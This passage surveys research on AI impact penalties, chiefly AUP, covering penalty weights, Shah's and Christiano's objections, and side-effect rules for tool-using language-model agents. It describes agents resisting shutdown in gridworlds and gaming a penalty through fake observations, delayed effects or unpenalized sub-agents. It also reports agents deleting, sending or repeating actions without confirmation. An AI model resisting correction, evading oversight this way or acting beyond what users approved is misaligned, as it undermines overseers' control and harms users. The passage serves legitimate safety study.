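An agent given a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting layout, caused fewer side effects than one given AUP on the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward on all four and usually none on the last. AUP had the advantage of barely penalizing changes the agent could easily undo, such as moving a crate.

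This is better evidence for goal-agnosticism than the gridworlds. The researchers tuned the settings on the first task only and reused them on the others, apart from changes to the training schedule. The same penalty weight reduced side effects whether the agent's task was to create cells or remove them. But all four rewards came from the same game, so the experiments did not test the weight on a goal with a very different scale. The lower reward on the third task also shows that AUP can interfere with the assigned task.

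Using more auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, using four or eight did worse than using one. The researchers were surprised and had no firm explanation.

### What should the weight be?

Dividing by the total attainable utility, as the simplified formula does, makes the penalty roughly independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. It does nothing about the scale of the primary reward, so the problem from the earlier vase example remains. Turner and colleagues showed that if the designers multiply the primary reward by a constant c, they must multiply the weight by c as well to keep the agent's behavior the same:

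cR − cλ × penalty = c × (R − λ × penalty)

With the scaled penalty, the whole score is multiplied by c, so the same actions still score highest.

In the gridworlds, reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. Every attainable utility drops to zero, so the sum of the changes equals the total it is divided by, and the scaled penalty is 1. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. This is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67 but negative at any weight above 1, and in the experiments the agent never finished at those weights. If the square earned 10 instead, finishing would be a net loss only at weights above 10.

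The penalty weight could also be set too high in SafeLife. It normally rose to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Turner and colleagues suggested lowering the penalty's weight until the agent does something useful, which should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that this procedure could skip the safe range. Turner said on AXRP that even if someone built a reliable way to limit an agent's impact, he expected competing companies to keep raising the limit a little further.

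### When will the designers correct the goal?

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* offers a way to derive the weight. Turner and colleagues assumed, as Turner's thesis did, that a human has a fixed chance p, at each step, of revealing the true reward function to the agent. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

average reward − p/(1 − p) × (average attainable utility by default − average attainable utility now)

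Both kinds of average cover every reward function that might be the true one. The default is what would have happened under a reference policy, such as doing nothing.

The right trade-off therefore depends on how soon the correction will come and which goals are plausible. If p is 0.01, the weight is about 0.01, and the agent should mostly do what looks best on average. If p is 0.5, the weight is 1, and at 0.9 it is 9, because the agent will soon need its options for a different goal. The formula also solves the problem of scale, since multiplying every plausible reward function by ten multiplies both parts of the formula by ten, so the weight can stay the same.

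The result doesn't justify AUP itself, though. In the model, the default term is the same whatever the agent does, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect its behavior. Gains in attainable utility also count in the agent's favor, while AUP penalizes them. Turner and colleagues warned that an agent that seeks such gains might prevent people from correcting it, but they left this danger out of their model by assuming that the agent cannot influence when the correction arrives. They had not derived AUP or any other existing method from the model, and they called the choice of baseline and of absolute change "more of an art than a science".

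The researchers used the model to evaluate AUP. In the crate and pacing-human gridworlds, they let the agent act for ten steps, then calculated how well it could do if it switched to each of 1,000 goals drawn at random for that gridworld. The AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty on 78% of the goals in the crate world, but on only 49% in the pacing-human world, where the median difference was close to zero. The researchers didn't know why the second result was weaker.

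They also tried a goal that rewards reaching the square and penalizes the side effect, along with its exact opposite. In the two worlds, AUP scored 472 and 495 points better on the first goal, and 2 and 20 points worse on the opposite. Avoiding the side effect therefore lowered the agent's score only slightly, even if the designers turned out to want the side effect.

Designers rarely know when they will discover a mistake, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the range of plausible goals is also hard to specify. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight of an AUP-like penalty while the system runs. They raise the weight after an observed loss and lower it otherwise, to keep the long-run rate of losses at or below a target the designers choose.

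## Can one penalty be safe and useful for every goal?

Adjusting a penalty's weight doesn't help if no setting is both safe and useful. In 2018, in comments on Turner's list of desiderata and on the first version of AUP, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that a measure with no information about human values can't both rule out every catastrophe and let the AI do useful things. He said he hadn't proved this, but he wanted anyone proposing a new measure to explain why the argument didn't apply to it.

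### Shah's argument

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A value-free measure gives an event the same score whatever people care about.
2. Whether the event is a catastrophe depends on what people care about.
3. To rule out every catastrophe, the measure therefore has to rule out anything that would be catastrophic under some set of values people might have had.
4. This includes almost everything useful, so the agent can do almost nothing.

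Shah's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that doesn't depend on human values gives AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours. It must therefore either allow AlphaGo in both worlds, including the one where it is a catastrophe, or forbid it in both, including ours, where it is harmless.

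Shah also gave the earlier example of a penalty of 2 on everything except doing nothing, which keeps the agent idle whatever its goal. If someone objects that the penalty should vary continuously with impact, it can be 2 plus any other impact measure.

Shah thought this penalty met every entry on Turner's list except "natural kind", which requires that the measure make intuitive sense. Turner answered that this entry counts too. Shah replied that what seems natural is subjective, whereas the penalty is objectively useless. Shah was right that the list had a gap, since it did not require the agent to be able to do anything. Turner said he was thinking about adding that requirement.

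Turner's own proposal had a failsafe that used almost the same penalty. In the 2018 version of AUP, if the reference action (such as making a paperclip) has no impact, every action except doing nothing gets a penalty of 1.01. Turner applied this rule to an imaginary agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. This agent can undo anything, so making a paperclip has no impact, and it does nothing. He conceded that the result was trivial.

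### Turner's replies

Turner's main reply was that people don't have goals like the one in the AlphaGo example. A program can win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, if only by shutting it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, while more benign events don't. His reply drew a concession that the example was extreme.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that people might really have the goal of never causing any extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner agreed that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations, but he considered that a separate problem. He also doubted that people's aversion to suffering is absolute. He thought impact measures should make sure that people can recover from bad events, rather than prevent every one.

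The reply weakens Shah's argument, because designers only need a measure that is safe under the values people actually have, while the third step requires safety under any values they might have had. But Turner then has to assume that whatever people would call a catastrophe also damages the ability to pursue many other goals. Although the agent can compute its penalty without information about people's values, the case for trusting that penalty depends on this assumption about them. Dai's example challenges the assumption, because an agent can cause suffering without changing what it is able to do.

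Turner also said that nobody had named a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue with low impact. AUP forbids some methods, but that makes a goal impossible only if no other method is left. Shah tentatively suggested one such goal, designing a robot to care for the elderly. He expected AUP would either block this or be lenient enough to let some other plan cause a catastrophe, partly because the robot's design might help people build a dangerous AI.

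Armstrong and Levinstein, and also Shah, raise a clearer case, an asteroid heading for Earth. If the agent does nothing, the asteroid destroys it and it can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Deflecting the asteroid raises the attainable utility of nearly all of them, so AUP penalizes the deflection, because it penalizes gains as much as losses. Penalizing only losses would let the agent save the planet, but in the gridworld tests that version of AUP also let the agent disable its off switch. In both cases the agent prevents something that would have ended its activity. To treat them differently, the measure needs information about which outcome people want.

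Turner hoped that people's reactions would supply some of this information. An AUP agent expects to lose its attainable utility if someone switches it off, so AUP penalizes it for changing the chance of that. If people commit to switching it off when it behaves badly, it has a reason to avoid actions they would disapprove of. Shah objected that the more AUP relies on this effect, the less value-agnostic it is. Turner pointed out that nobody has to supply data about values. However, the agent still has to predict what people will dislike, which is a good part of learning what they value.

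### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, who cowrote the low-impact paper, proposed a more everyday test. A bucket of water stands beside a swimming pool, and the agent's shortest path would knock the bucket in. People probably don't care if it holds ordinary water, but they may care a lot if it holds some special kind.

The spill is equally irreversible in both cases, so a value-free measure can give both the same score. Suppose the shortcut adds 0.1 to the reward and the spill counts as 0.5 of impact. The agent then walks around both buckets if the penalty weight is above 0.2 and knocks both over if it is below 0.2, so no weight produces the right behavior in both cases.

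Krakovna answered that designers can lower the penalty weight when the agent is crossing to put out a fire, so that it takes the direct route. They can also give more weight to particular states or auxiliary goals, so that losing the special water counts for more than losing ordinary water. Designers might infer these weights from the way people have already arranged the world. Krakovna didn't think a measure had to be value-agnostic, as long as it needed less information about preferences than learning human values in general would. Armstrong agreed and added that people with very different values can still agree about what counts as low impact.

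Lowering the weight for the fire requires designers to look at the goal and makes the agent less careful about everything else on its route. Weighting the states is better because the same weights apply to every goal, although the measure is then no longer value-agnostic. On AXRP, Krakovna credited Shah with the point that a useful measure can't be value-agnostic. She still thought that keeping a separate low-impact term, even one learned from human preferences, might make the reward function easier to interpret.

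The bucket alone is a mild problem, since an unnecessary detour loses the agent only 0.1. The problem becomes serious when a useful job has many irreversible effects that nobody minds.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised an objection in the 2018 comments about jobs that require a large impact. He expected increasingly powerful AI to make the world change ever faster, until people had little idea what was going on and had to rely on AI to get anywhere. They would want AI systems to help them negotiate and enforce agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more objective impact than this help. He thought low impact made sense if everyone had decided against transforming the world with AI and mainly feared doing so by accident, but he considered this unlikely.

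Turner replied that limits on each agent's impact would slow the changes down, and that low-impact agents might still answer technical questions. But the limits would slow the changes only if most developers kept to them, and Turner later expected competing companies to keep raising them. Christiano's objection seems the harder one for a goal-agnostic penalty to meet, because it doesn't depend on unusual values or exotic physics.

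### The goal returns to the formula

An agent with an impact penalty has a reason to lower its measured impact without lowering its real impact. Turner listed several ways an agent could do this under AUP. It could build a device that feeds it false observations, so that its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals appears unchanged. It could also delay the effects of its actions until after the period the penalty covers.

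Turner thought that all these tricks include steps that an agent pursuing only its primary goal wouldn't take. He therefore proposed "intent verification". For each action, the agent compares how well it could achieve the primary goal after acting with how well it could do after waiting. An action that brings no improvement gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any goal can offset. An agent that has to paint a wall can pick up a brush without this penalty, but would get it for building the device.

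Intent verification uses the primary goal, so a penalty that includes this check is no longer goal-agnostic even in the weakest sense. Designers can still insert any goal, but a wrong goal now also determines which actions pass the check. In the earlier front-door example, intent verification would penalize the agent for closing the door, because doing so protects the vase from the wind but doesn't help the agent get to the store.

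One commenter doubted that intent verification would work against sub-agents, which are other AIs that the agent builds. A sub-agent could gather enormous resources while canceling out every change that the penalty would count. Turner answered that building it would fail intent verification because it wouldn't advance the primary goal. The commenter replied that building it would pass if the sub-agent also did one slightly helpful thing for that goal. Turner hoped to catch this by checking very small actions one at a time, since some of them wouldn't advance the goal. He left open whether plans can be divided finely enough.

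In 2020 Turner went further and made the primary goal the only auxiliary goal. With any other auxiliary goal, an agent might become far better at its primary goal without a measurable change in its ability to achieve the auxiliary one. This can't happen if the two are the same. After several revisions, the penalty was

penalty weight × max(V(action) − V(no-op), 0) / cost of waiting

V is how well the agent could achieve its primary goal from the next step on, and the loss from waiting is how much it loses by doing nothing for one step. Only gains count toward the penalty, because an agent that becomes worse at its own goal isn't gaining power. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent resisted correction only at weights of 0.125 or less. With the earlier one-step version of AUP, it resisted at any weight up to 1.

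The new penalty requires no information about human values. Designers can apply the same method to any goal, but they need the goal to compute the penalty. The penalty also leaves out the reward for the current step. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that it is therefore safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe, which depends on the goal.

A commenter called Ofer first pointed out that a sub-agent could evade this version too. In Armstrong's account, the agent programs the sub-agent to wait one step before pursuing the goal if construction finishes on time, and to start at once if it finishes a step late. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected result, so the agent is not penalized for building. Once the sub-agent exists, the original agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing while the sub-agent pursues the goal unpenalized.

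### Why Turner withdrew the list

On July 31, 2020, Turner added a note to his list of desiderata saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. He had already come to think that people were arguing about the entries with different purposes for impact measures in mind. He preferred to start with designers' need for an AI that ends up doing the right thing, even if they have to correct it a few times. An agent can prevent that outcome by making the right goal much harder to achieve, or by becoming too powerful for them to correct.

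The note directed readers to *Reframing Impact*, a series in which Turner asked for a measure that is easy to specify, rates catastrophes as high-impact and rates reasonable plans as low-impact. These criteria are close to Shah's list, which Turner had called "about right", and they include the usefulness requirement missing from his own earlier list.

Turner argued that the measure needn't be perfect. If it rates catastrophes as, say, ten times as impactful as any reasonable plan, designers can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something helpful. But whether a tenfold margin is enough depends on the goal. Suppose a reasonable plan has a reward of 0.2 and an impact of 1, while a catastrophe has a reward of 1 and an impact of 10. The agent adopts the reasonable plan once the weight drops just below 0.2, when the catastrophe still scores about −1 after the penalty.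 If the reasonable plan's reward is only 0.05, the catastrophe becomes worthwhile first, at a weight just below 0.1.

Turner's later warning against treating reward functions as goals raises a different problem, because the penalty is part of the reward. Hubinger had raised a related doubt in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a response to Turner's series. Turner had suggested that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective "without assuming anything about the objective". Hubinger replied that designers normally add the measure to the objective they use for training. If the trained model pursues something other than that objective, adding a penalty to the objective has little effect.

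If the model does pursue the training objective but the objective itself is wrong, a penalty could help. Hubinger thought that a penalty would have to capture nearly everything people might care about to solve this problem completely, and he didn't see what it would then add. Solving the problem completely is a higher standard than preventing catastrophes, so this doubt is less damaging than the one about training.

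Hubinger was more optimistic about using AUP's mathematics to check whether a procedure for making decisions favors some goals over others. AUP averages the size of the changes across goals, while his measure takes the standard deviation of the gains. If a procedure improves the results for three goals by 2 each, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0. If it improves them by 4, 2 and 0, the average is still 2 but the standard deviation is about 1.6, which shows the procedure isn't neutral. A commenter noted that no procedure can help with some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, so even a neutral one could look biased.

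### Rules for language-model agents

Many current AI agents are language models that use software tools, such as an email program or a calendar. Their developers give them written instructions about side effects. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, lists "controlling side effects" among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details of their instructions "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

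Anthropic puts more emphasis on the model's character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of the wisdom to act well on good values. Anthropic therefore aims to give its Claude models good values, knowledge and wisdom. It also wants them not to undermine appropriate human oversight. AUP was meant to produce a similar deference to correction through a penalty, without teaching the agent any values.

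These instructions are neither goal-agnostic nor value-agnostic, because to follow them a model has to understand what the user asked for and what the user would object to. This makes the bucket of water case much easier, since the model can read a label on the bucket or ask someone. But it also creates the weakness Turner wanted to avoid, because a model that has learned the wrong values may misjudge which side effects matter.

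Labels on tools are closer to a goal-agnostic measure. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces a test environment in which every tool has such a label. A tool is destructive if nobody can undo its effects, and the agent must get the user's confirmation before calling it. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipient will have read it.

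In one set of tests, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. More capable agents also make changes that nobody asked for. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents repeated a change in 56–74% of cases where their first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. A user who wanted one order could end up with two.

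A tool's label is the same whatever the task, but it makes the agent ask the user for confirmation, whereas an impact measure subtracts a number from the reward. Turner had rejected constraints as too rigid, and a ban on destructive tools would stop an agent from making an omelette. Asking for confirmation avoids this problem because the user can let the agent break the eggs but not the vase. Nobody has to choose a penalty weight, and multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change whether the agent must ask. But a person has to be available and understand what the agent is proposing.

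Some developers enforce limits from outside the model. Kovalenko and Redchych describe a guard called POLAR that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Such a guard doesn't depend on the model's goal or on whether training instilled the right one, so it avoids Hubinger's main objection. But blocking hard-to-reverse calls brings back the omelette problem unless someone can authorize exceptions.

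Both labels and guards also need an accurate account of what each tool call does. A census of 98,291 tools found that labels were common but too coarse to give that account. Training models to ask for confirmation helps only partly. The models Kovalenko and Redchych trained asked much less often when the tools were unfamiliar, and adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.
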